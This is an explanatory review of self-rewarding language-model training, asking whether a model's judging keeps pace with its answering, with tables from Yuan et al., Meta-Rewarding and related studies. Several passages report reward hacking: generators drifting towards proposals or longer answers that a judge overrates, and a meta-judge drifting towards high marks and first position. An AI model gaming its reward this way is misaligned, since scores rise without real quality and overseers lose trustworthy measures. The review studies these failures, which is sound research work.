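# Does a language model's judging keep pace with its generation in self-rewarding training?

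## What is a self-rewarding loop, and what would it mean for its judge to keep pace?

A large language model learns to write by predicting text, and developers then train it further to answer requests well. Much of this further training uses comparisons that show which of two answers to the same request is better. People used to supply these comparisons, either directly or through a second model trained to imitate their choices. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model supply them itself. The model answers prompts, scores its own answers, trains on the scores, and repeats the process.

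That cycle is a self-rewarding loop, and one pass through it is a round. The model is the generator when it answers and the judge when it scores. The loop depends on the judge being able to tell better answers from worse ones, even as the generator and its answers keep changing.

### One round of the loop

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 good human-made answers and 1,630 worked examples of grading built from human rankings. They used no new human labels after that.

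Each round begins with new prompts. In the main experiments a separate, fixed model wrote these, so the loop was not completely closed. The generator samples four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. The same model then follows an instruction to grade each answer out of five. It adds one point if the answer is relevant, another if it covers a substantial part of the question, and so on up to a fifth for an expert answer that fits the question closely. It writes a short justification before giving the score. Because scores vary between attempts, it grades each answer three times and takes the average. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair, unless their scores are equal. Training on these pairs produces a new model, which generates and grades the answers in the next round.

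Prompting a language model to grade text is called "LLM-as-a-judge", a term from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The judge can grade one answer at a time, compare two side by side, or grade with a reference solution in view. These formats can give conflicting results. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when it sees both together. The wording of the instruction also matters, so a "judge" is always a model together with a prompt. An early version of the Llama 2 model agreed with human orderings on 65.1% of pairs under the additive scale, but on only 26.6% under a differently worded five-point scale.

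Papers have also used the term "self-rewarding" more loosely since 2024. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for instance, the reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, with no grading prompt.

The training step is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older method fits a separate reward model to human comparisons, then adjusts the language model by trial and error until it earns high rewards. DPO trains on the comparisons directly. For a prompt with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimizes

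$$
-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.
$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$, and $p_0(y)$ is the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the training. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is how many times more likely the answer has become. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely than it was and the rejected answer becomes less likely. Pairs that the model orders most wrongly have the most influence on training. At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626 at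 $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used.

The judge's marks don't appear in this formula. They only determine which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, so a pair marked 4.0 and 3.7 is treated the same as a pair marked 5 and 1. If the judge ranks a pair the wrong way round, training makes the worse answer more likely.

### The hope behind a judge that changes

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the reward model once and then freeze it. The generator cannot learn distinctions that the reward model cannot make, however long training runs. Yuan and colleagues saw both the human data and the frozen model fitted to it as limits on the generator. In their self-rewarding loop, the judge shares the generator's weights, so it changes every round. They expected it to improve because grading an answer is itself an instruction-following task, and a model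 that follows instructions better may also grade better. They tested one model for three rounds and found that its judging improved along with its generation, though they expected the effect to level off.

Because the generator and the judge share weights, each round of training changes the judge, but it doesn't necessarily improve it. Every pair that a round produces is a pair of answers, and no part of the training signal rewards good judgments, so any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta and two universities, argues that if judging doesn't improve, training the generator soon saturates or, worse, ends in reward hacking, where the score rises but real quality does not.

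### How researchers measure a judge

The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the judge puts in the same order as some outside standard. For longer lists, rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share reversed, while Spearman's correlation compares the answers' positions in the two rankings. Both run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Four answers form six pairs, so if the judge reverses one pair, pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, and Kendall's τ is 0.67.

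The better judge by pairwise accuracy may not be the better judge by rank correlation. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that all matched human choices on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The judges recovered the overall ranking well when they erred mainly on pairs close in quality, but much less well when they erred on pairs far apart in quality.

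A judge's agreement score can depend heavily on how ties are counted. Suppose a judge ties on 60 pairs out of 100 and orders 34 of the other 40 correctly. Its agreement is 85% if ties are excluded, but 64% if each tie earns half a point, as in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues instead treated a tie as a third possible verdict, so random guessing scores 33% rather than 50%. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66% of the time with ties included and 85% without, while the experts agreed with one another 63% and 81% of the time. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that judges of search results still tied on roughly 24% to 45% of pairs, but were right on at least 85% of the rest.

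Each of these numbers also depends on the standard the judge is compared against. Human rankings are the usual choice for open-ended answers, though people disagree with each other. Where no human labels exist, researchers often use a stronger model, as the meta-rewarding work did with GPT-4. The result then measures how closely the judge agrees with that model, including where that model is wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 with the default prompt accepted wrong solutions to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when it was given a reference answer. Known answers, from mathematics problems or from running code, are the most reliable standard, but they exist only for some tasks and are mostly unavailable for chat, where self-rewarding loops began.

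### Three meanings of keeping pace

"The judge kept pace" can mean that its accuracy on a *fixed test set* held up or rose. Yuan and colleagues measured this on replies from the Open Assistant dataset that people had ranked. Because the test set is the same every round, any change in accuracy comes from the judge. But people wrote those replies, and in the loop the judge grades replies that the model generated.

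Keeping pace can also mean that the judge stays accurate on *the current generator's own answers*. This is closer to what training requires, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that benchmark scores may be a misleading measure of it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* partly tests for it by having judges assess answers from the model that began the loop, on the grounds that these are more like what the judge sees in training than human-written text is, though they are still not the latest generator's answers.

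The third possibility is that the judge separates the answers well enough to make *another round useful*. An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose a judge orders two answers correctly 90% of the time when they differ by two quality points and 60% of the time when they differ by half a point. Early in the loop, the generator's answers vary widely in quality, so 80% of pairs are two points apart and the rest are half a point apart. The judge's accuracy on them is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. Some rounds later, the answers are more consistent and only 20% of pairs are two points apart, so accuracy falls to 66%. The judge is as skilled as before, and would score 75% both times on a fixed test set with equal numbers of wide and narrow pairs. Even if it had improved to 92% and 64%, its accuracy on the generator's late answers would be about 70%.

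The value of a round falls faster than the accuracy. Choosing the judge's favourite from a pair, instead of picking at random, gains on average the quality difference times the judge's accuracy above one half: 0.8 points for a wide pair and 0.05 for a narrow one. Across the mix, the gain drops from 0.65 points to 0.20. (This gain from selection is the idea behind what researchers call the generation–verification gap.)

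The numbers are made up, but the pattern is well documented. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard account of paired comparisons, the chance of the right verdict rises smoothly with the difference in quality. A judge that is right 90% of the time when answers differ by two points should be right 63% of the time when they differ by half a point. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the models behind the two answers grew further apart in strength. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured GPT-5 at 66.3% on small quality gaps and 94.1% on large ones. Newer models also show the effect, at least on hard material. In *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 ranked candidates by properties such as solubility at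 close to chance when the true values were similar, and reached only about 65% at the widest gaps. Answers do grow more alike in practice. In the self-rewarding loop that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by an outside model, shrank ninefold.

Growing similarity can drag a judge's accuracy down towards 50% but not below it, so a fall below 50% must have another cause. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed such a fall in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They trained a generator to propose changes to the way other language models learn, and rewarded it with a frozen judge's predictions of how much each change would help. They also tested some of the proposals. During training, the judge's pairwise accuracy on the generator's current proposals fell from 72% to 37%, as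 the generator drifted towards proposals that the judge overrated. One harmful optimizer change that the judge predicted would help grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals for one family of models. When the researchers regularly gave the judge real results for the generator's top-rated proposals, its accuracy stayed at 61% or above. This was not strictly a self-rewarding loop, since the judge and generator were separate models and the task was far from chat. But it shows that a judge can fall behind even when its weights don't change, and that an outside anchor (information about quality from somewhere other than the judge's own scores) can help it keep up.

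High accuracy does not guarantee a useful round, either. Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the generator is likely to produce. Their proof applies to reinforcement learning, where the size of the score difference drives the update. A DPO loop uses only which answer scored higher, so the corresponding failure is a tie, which removes the pair from training. When Yuan and colleagues left out the grading examples, the judge's scores clustered around 4 or broke the required format, and the first batch shrank from 3,964 pairs to 541.

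A judge's scores can also look accurate overall but be much less accurate for comparing answers to the same prompt. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing answers by GPT-5's scores captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choice would have brought over random choice. Much of the overall agreement came from identifying which prompts drew weak answers from everyone, which doesn't help a loop that only compares answers to the same prompt.

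For tasks with right and wrong answers, where the judge accepts or rejects each answer, the useful measure is discrimination, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Plain accuracy can mislead here in the opposite direction from the example above. A judge that accepts everything has a discrimination of zero, but its accuracy rises from 50% to 80% if the generator goes from 50% correct to 80% correct.

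## Did the judge improve in the first self-rewarding experiments?

The judge improved on Yuan and colleagues' test, but most of the rise in its pairwise accuracy came before the self-rewarding loop began, from training on examples filtered using human rankings. The loop added about 3 points. Yuan and colleagues suggested that the model became better at judging because it had become better at answering, but later experiments only partly support this explanation.

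### How much of the gain came from the loop

The judge's training and test examples both came from the human-ranked replies in Open Assistant. That dataset contains no written gradings, so Yuan and colleagues generated them with a baseline model, Llama 2 70B trained on the 3,200 good answers alone. They kept a grading only if its scores put the replies in the same order as people had. They also discarded some examples with a score of 4, which the baseline gave very often. That left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

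The loop started with a second model, trained on both the answers and the gradings. This model produced 3,964 pairs for the first round, and its successor produced 6,942 for the second. Yuan and colleagues count the initial training as the first of their three iterations, so only the last two used pairs produced by the models themselves.

| | Baseline (answers only) | Start of loop (answers and gradings) | After first round | After second round |
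|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generator** | | | | |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | not reported | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| **Judge** | | | | |
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |
| Whole order correct | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Top-scored answers that people also ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

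The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The generator's win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first round and 5.1 in the second, while the judge's pairwise accuracy rose by 1.7 and then 1.3. The judge's accuracy ended 16.6 points above the baseline, with 13.6 of those points coming from the grading examples and 3.0 from the loop.

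The rank correlations suggest the opposite, since roughly three quarters of the rise in both Spearman's correlation and Kendall's τ came during the loop. It is hard to say which measure is more reliable, because they seem inconsistent with each other. If the judge had ordered every pair, an accuracy of 81.7% would imply a τ of about 0.63, roughly twice the reported value. Since each prompt had fewer than three replies on average, such a judge should also have got the whole order right far more often than the reported 14.3% of the time.

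Ties are the most likely explanation. The paper's definition of pairwise accuracy doesn't mention them. If the calculation excludes them, the 81.7% covers only pairs to which the judge gave different scores. The training loop may then have helped mainly by getting the judge to give different scores to more pairs, which would raise the correlations without changing accuracy much. That would still be useful, because tied pairs aren't used for training.

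On every measure, the judge gained less in the second round than in the first, although the second round had 75% more training pairs. Kendall's τ rose by 0.062 in the first round and 0.009 in the second. The share of rankings that the judge got entirely right stopped rising, and the share of its top-scored answers that people also ranked first fell slightly. This is consistent with the paper's prediction that the effect would level off, though two rounds are too few to establish a trend. Meanwhile, the generator's win rate rose almost as much in the second round as in the first.

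### Could the gain be chance?

The 3.0-point gain is small enough that the size of the test matters. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many pairs the test contained, but they do report an average of 2.85 ranked replies per prompt. At that average, the 541 test examples would yield about 500 pairs if each example is a single reply, or about 1,430 if each is a prompt.

On 500 pairs, a gain of 3.0 points means that the judge got a net 15 more pairs right. Each version of the judge graded the same items, so the uncertainty depends on how many pairs went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a share $d$ of $n$ pairs changed in this way, the standard error of the gain is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$:

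| Pairs in the test | If 10% of pairs changed | If 20% of pairs changed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,430 | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |

The loop's gain is between 1.5 and 3.6 standard errors. It is probably real, but the smaller test would leave considerable doubt. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because pairs that share a reply are not independent and any ties would shrink the sample. The gains from individual rounds are even harder to distinguish from chance, as is the 1.1-point fall in the last row of the judge's results. The 13.6-point gain from the grading examples is far outside this range.

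The wording of the grading instruction affected the results much more than the loop did. Under a differently worded scale, the baseline dropped to 26.6%, a fall almost 13 times the size of the loop's gain, and its Spearman correlation turned negative, at −0.18. Yuan and colleagues tracked the judge across rounds under only one instruction. The loop used that same instruction, so the results measure a skill the loop needed, but they don't show that the model became a better judge in general.

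### What the test could not detect

The generator's answers also grew longer, from an average length of 1,092 on AlpacaEval at the start of the loop to 1,552 after the first round and 2,552 after the second. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to be rated higher, so some of the increase in win rate may reflect length rather than quality. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which. Later models again had a larger advantage over the baseline, which suggests that GPT-4's preferences don't fully explain the gains, although people can also favour longer answers.

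Answers grew longer from round to round, perhaps partly because the judge, which chose the training pairs, scored long ones highly. A test on human-written replies, which did not lengthen, could easily miss a judge that was starting to overrate length.

Yuan and colleagues called their findings preliminary because they had run the loop in only one setting. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* later reran the method as a control, on a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. The difference in size may matter a good deal, since *CREAM* (2024) reports that models of around 7 billion parameters struggle to give accurate rewards when prompted to act as judges. *CREAM* modifies the loop to keep its rankings consistent between rounds, but even then ranking accuracy did not exceed 70%.

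### Does better answering make a better judge?

The self-made pairs contained no gradings, so Yuan and colleagues attributed the judge's improvement during the loop to better instruction-following in general. Their other results don't settle whether this explanation is right. Adding the grading examples to the initial training left the model's answers about as good as before, with 30.5% wins and 30.9% losses against the baseline. They attributed this to gradings and answers looking like very different kinds of text, but that difference also makes it less clear why practice at answering should improve grading. They also ran the loop from the baseline model, which hadn't been trained on grading examples. A rise in judge accuracy there would have been good evidence for their explanation, but they reported only that the model's answers improved, by less than in the main experiment.

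#### A loop for mathematics

The original loop helped least with mathematics and reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to mathematics by having the model judge one step of a solution at a time. The model proposes six next steps, compares them in pairs, and scores each by the number of others it beats. The best and worst steps become a training pair, and the solution continues from the best one.

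Zhang and colleagues began with two Qwen2.5-Math models, of 7 and 72 billion parameters, and trained each on about 4,200 examples of judging steps. The correct verdicts came from a trained reward model and OpenAI's o1. Zhang's team kept only the pairs of steps on which the two agreed and o1 gave the same verdict in either order. This initial training raised judge accuracy from 57.2% to 92.8% for the smaller model and from 73.4% to 95.6% for the larger one. The team then ran three rounds of the loop without adding judging examples.

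| | Start of loop | After first round | After second round | After third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B model** | | | | |
| Judge accuracy | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| Average mathematics score | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| **72B model** | | | | |
| Judge accuracy | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Average mathematics score | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

Judge accuracy is best described as flat after the initial training, while both generators gained more than 4 points. Zhang and colleagues describe judge accuracy as rising, falling slightly and rising again, and they attribute the final rise to the models' better mathematics. But the test had only 500 pairs, and the final rise amounts to three more correct verdicts for the smaller model and two for the larger one.

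This is weak evidence against the idea that answering skill carries over to judging. A judge that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, and the filtering probably removed many of the difficult pairs that would have revealed an improvement. The experiment suggests that three rounds of training on solutions need not damage a judge. The larger model's judgments also remained useful. Using them to choose among its own steps raised its average score by 2.3 points before the loop and by 1.8 points after it.

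#### Training one skill and testing the other

A more direct test of the hypothesis is to train a model only on answering and then see how its judging changes. Chen, Wang and colleagues did this with three Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026). They rewarded one copy of each model for solving mathematics problems correctly and another only for telling whether its own solutions were correct. Both rewards were based on known answers, so this was not a self-rewarding loop. Every copy then judged a set of solutions from a different model.

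| Model | Judge accuracy before training | After training on answering | After training on judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that improving a model's answers does not improve its judging to match. Results from their two smaller models support this, but the 7B model's judging improved nearly as much from practice at answering (4.4 points) as from practice at judging (5.0 points). The effect of answering practice on judging may depend on model size, but three models are too few to show that, and Yuan and colleagues' model was ten times as large as the largest of them.

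Skill carried over more reliably from judging to solving than from solving to judging. The copies trained only to judge solved an average of 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, in order of size, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the copies trained to solve problems.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, also trained a model to judge and then tested its other skills. They trained a 32B Qwen2.5 base model on about 40,000 examples, most of them judging tasks and the rest ordinary chat. It scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, while the standard instruction-tuned version scored 87.0. The two models scored about the same on general benchmarks, at 83.4 and 83.1. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to judge improves general ability, but they don't give the base model's general score,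 so it is unclear how much the training added. They left the connection between a model's answers and its judgments on the same question to future work.

#### Are better answerers also better judges?

Other researchers have compared many finished models instead of training one, and found that models that answer well tend to judge well. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by how GPT-4o rated their answers, and again by how closely their verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.839 on prompts from AlpacaEval and 0.971 on the more technical prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark.

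Those figures leave out more than half of the comparisons, because GPT-4o changed its verdict on them when the two answers swapped places. With them included, the correlations were 0.743 and 0.793. GPT-4o was also the standard used to measure both skills, so a model that resembled it would tend to do well on both.

Using questions with known answers avoids that problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others, and measured how often they chose the right one when exactly one of the two was right. Models that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate judges, with correlations of 0.795 in mathematics, 0.708 in factual knowledge and 0.899 in programming.

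But this measure favours models that answer well, even if they can't judge at all. Suppose a strong model has the right answer in 90% of these comparisons, a weak model has it in 40%, and both always choose their own answer. Their accuracies as judges will be 90% and 40%. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved somewhat like this. When it was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models were generally more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong, though they were wrong less often.

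In a self-rewarding loop, the model judges only its own answers, so it cannot favour them over another model's. It may still accept mistakes that it makes when answering.

Comparisons between models have another weakness as evidence for Yuan and colleagues' hypothesis. A larger model with more training is likely to be better at most tasks, including answering and judging, which would produce a strong correlation even if training on one skill never improved the other. Liu and colleagues say their result would support self-improvement if the correlation also held during training, but they leave open whether it does.

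Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, looked for the link within individual models. They had 11 models answer questions and then judge other models' answers to the same questions. For each question they recorded whether the model answered correctly ($G$), whether it judged correctly ($J$), and whether the answer it judged was correct ($A$).

They included $A$ because easy questions can create a misleading correlation. On an easy question, the judge and the other model will probably both have the right answer. Judges in this study also leaned towards the verdict "correct", so they were usually right about such answers whether or not they had checked them. A partial correlation removes this effect:

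$$
r_{GJ\mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}.
$$

Each $r$ on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three records. For example, if answering and judging correlate with each other at 0.4, and with $A$ at 0.4 and 0.5 respectively, the partial correlation is only about 0.25.

Like the other studies, Lin and colleagues found that models that were better at answering questions were usually better judges. But for a given model, answering a particular question correctly was only weakly linked to correctly judging someone else's answer to it. Of the 33 partial correlations, one for each of the 11 models on each of three datasets, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5.

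The models' tendency to label answers "correct" helps to explain why. Llama 3.1 405B often failed to reject wrong answers even on multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly itself. On those questions, it scored 0.96 when judging right answers but only 0.60 when judging wrong ones.

Lin and colleagues strengthened the link by giving each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were now above 0.5. On the multiple-choice questions, the reference made judging more accurate only for models that answered more than about half of them correctly, since a wrong reference can lead a judge to reject a right answer. Yuan and colleagues' judge graded without a reference, so better answers could not improve its judgments in this direct way.

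## Does training the judge with a meta-judge keep it improving?

Training a model to answer better doesn't reliably improve its judging. Training it on its own judgments is more direct, but requires a way to decide which judgments are good. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, from July 2024, used the model itself for this, in a third role as meta-judge. The method produced a better generator than an ordinary self-rewarding loop did, but the judge's agreement with human rankings rose in the second round and then fell back to roughly its starting level. A method from August 2026 improved judges more clearly, but its training also had to stop before they got worse.

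### How a meta-judge produces training data

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They trained it on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples, then ran four rounds on 5,000 prompts each. In every round, the generator wrote seven answers to each prompt, and the judge gave each answer eleven separate marks out of five, for a total of about 385,000 marks per round. An answer's score was the average of its marks.

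The scores are then used to pick two answers for a training pair, as in the original loop, but with a correction for length because judges tend to favour long answers. The method treats all scores near the top as equal and takes the shortest of those answers as the chosen one. It takes the longest of the answers near the bottom as the rejected one. A setting called ρ controls how close to the top or bottom a score must be. If scores run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.3, the top group starts at 4.4 and the bottom group ends at 3.6. Setting ρ to 0 turns the correction off.

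The new step builds pairs of judgments. For each prompt, the method picks the answer whose eleven marks vary most, since the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge is then given the prompt, the answer, the grading scale and two of the judgments, and picks the more accurate one. It compares all 55 pairs of judgments in both orders, because the order can affect its choice. The method also corrects for position when it counts wins. If the judgment shown first wins 70% of the time, a win from first place counts 0.3 and a win from second place counts 0.7.

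These wins give each judgment an Elo rating, a type of score that chess federations use to rank players. The method finds the ratings $\varepsilon$ that best fit the results under the Bradley–Terry model:

$$
P(m \text{ beats } n) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon_m}}{e^{\varepsilon_m} + e^{\varepsilon_n}}.
$$

A judgment rated one point above another should win 73% of the time. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments become a training pair, unless the highest-rated one is over 1,100 characters in the first round or 1,000 in the second. The model then trains by DPO on the answer pairs and judgment pairs together.

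The loop now trains the judge, but no part of it trains the meta-judge. The meta-judge changes only because it shares weights with the other two roles, so any improvement in it is a side effect. The original method had the same weakness with its judge.

The researchers trained the judge this way only in the first two of the four rounds. In the last two, they trained the model only on pairs of answers, though its judging still changed because it used the same weights to judge and to answer. The researchers say the meta-judge remained sensitive to position despite the corrections, and that this hindered further improvement in the third round.

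### What the generator gained

As a control, the team ran the original self-rewarding loop with the same starting model and the same number of prompts and rounds. The AlpacaEval figures below are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the advantage that longer answers have with the GPT-4 grader. Arena-Hard is a similar benchmark with harder prompts.

| | Seed model | Start of loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
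|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlpacaEval 2** | | | | | | |
| With meta-judge | 22.9% | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Without | 22.9% | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| **Arena-Hard** | | | | | | |
| With meta-judge | 20.6% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 29.1% |
| Without | 20.6% | 24.2% | 23.2% | 26.3% | 28.2% | 27.3% |

The control, trained without a meta-judge, achieved about three quarters of the improvement on AlpacaEval. The remaining 4 points are hard to interpret. The two arms were 2.3 points apart after the second round but only 0.6 apart after the third, and most of the final gap opened in the fourth round, well after judge training had stopped. On Arena-Hard, the control was ahead after three rounds. The final gap was 1.8 points, and each score has a 95% interval of about ±2 points.

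The arms also differed in length correction. In the control, it was off for three rounds and weak in the fourth (ρ = 0.1), while in the meta-judge arm it was on from the second round, at 0.32 and later 0.4. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a review of how studies of self-improving systems test their claims, points out that the Meta-Rewarding team compared length settings on the same benchmark that it reports, which can favour whichever setting scores well there. Raising ρ to 0.3 in the control's last round lifted its win rate only to 35.8%, so that round's setting doesn't explain the gap, though the settings in earlier rounds might explain some of it.

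GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and it may share some of the judge's tastes. Chen and colleagues show how that would distort a result. Let $b$ be the amount by which the judge overrates a model's answers, and let $\lambda$ be the fraction of this bias that the outside grader shares. Then, on average,

$$
\text{measured gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda \times (b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}}).
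$$

If training changes the answers so that the judge overrates them by 6 points more than before, and the grader shares half of that bias, the measured gain is 3 points too high. Testing on new prompts does not remove this error, because it comes from the grader. The error could inflate the gains of both arms, but it would inflate the gap between them only if the meta-judge arm had moved further towards the kind of answer that both the judge and the grader overrate.

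Still, on balance, the evidence suggests that the meta-judge does help the generator. The meta-judge arm also scored higher on MT-Bench (8.29 out of 10 against 8.03), a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades too. Using a larger outside judge did not work as well. When the team replaced the model's own judge in the first round with Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times the model's size, the win rate was 24.6%, slightly below its value at the start of the loop. The team suspects that the reward model favoured long answers.

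### What happened to the judge

The team tested each judge in three ways. The first used 190 prompts with 580 human-ranked replies from Open Assistant. The other two used answers from the seed model, with GPT-4's preferences as the standard. Ties count as half in all the figures below.

| | Seed model | Start of loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with human rankings** | | | | | | |
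| With meta-judge | 62.8% | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Without | 62.8% | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| **Agreement with GPT-4, fixed pairs** | | | | | | |
| With meta-judge | 56.0% | 51.5% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| Without | 56.0% | 51.5% | 56.5% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 53.0% |
| **Agreement with GPT-4, self-chosen pairs** | | | | | | |
| With meta-judge | 55.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
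| Without | 55.8% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 64.4% |

#### Agreement with people

After four rounds, neither judge was clearly better than the seed model. The judge trained with a meta-judge scored 0.2 points above it, and the control scored 1.3 points below. The grading examples added only 0.4 points here, although they had raised the accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' much larger model by 13.6 points.

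The peak of 66.6% in the second round, 3.8 points above the seed model, is the best evidence that training on judgments helped. The test has 580 replies to 190 prompts, so it must contain at least 600 pairs. If a fifth of the verdicts changed between two versions of a judge, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points. The rise is roughly twice that, but choosing the best of four rounds makes it look somewhat stronger than it is.

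Much of the dip in agreement before the peak came from ties. Agreement fell to 57.7% in the first round but was 62.0% excluding ties, which implies that the judge gave equal scores to about 35% of pairs, up from about 10% at the start of the loop. By the second round, that share had fallen back to about 9%, and agreement excluding ties had reached 68.3%.

The team attributes the later decline to distribution shift. The judge trains on the model's own answers, which become less and less like the human-written replies in the test. Judge training also stopped just before the decline, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the control's agreement fell by 3.9 points in the same round and its judge had never trained on judgments. Distribution shift could explain a drop in both arms, and so could chance. A better test would have compared the judges on human-labeled answers from the latest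 generator, but the team had no such labels.

#### Agreement with GPT-4

To build the fixed pairs, the researchers took two of the seed model's answers to each prompt and kept the pair only if GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders. They tested every judge on the 170 pairs that remained, so each pair is worth 0.6 points. A judge that guessed at random would score between 42.5% and 57.5% in about 95% of such tests. Nine of the ten distinct results in the table fall inside that range, one of them barely. The final difference between the arms is 4.5 points, or seven or eight pairs. It is in the direction the team hoped for, but it is weak evidence.

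Agreement with GPT-4 is higher on the self-chosen pairs, partly because of how the test works. Each judge scores seven answers to a prompt, and the test checks whether GPT-4 also prefers the judge's highest-scored answer to its lowest-scored one. These pairs are easier to judge than random pairs because the two answers usually differ more in quality.

An idealized calculation gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose a judge's scores and the true quality of the answers both follow bell curves and correlate at only 0.25. The judge will order a random pair correctly 58% of the time. With the same skill, it will correctly order the answers it scores highest and lowest out of seven 69% of the time.

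The self-chosen test does have the merit of using pairs close to those that matter for training, since the loop trains on the answers a judge scores highest and lowest. On this test, the meta-judge helped early on. The team highlights a 12.3-point lead over the control's judge in the second round, with ties excluded. By the fourth round the lead had shrunk to 0.9 points, or 0.1 with ties included, because the control's judge had caught up without any training on judgments.

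### How the meta-judge drifted

The meta-judge got worse. When two judgments gave an answer different marks, it chose the one with the higher mark 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. It also chose the judgment shown first more often, in 68% of all comparisons, up from 44%. When the two judgments gave the same mark, it chose the first one 88% of the time.

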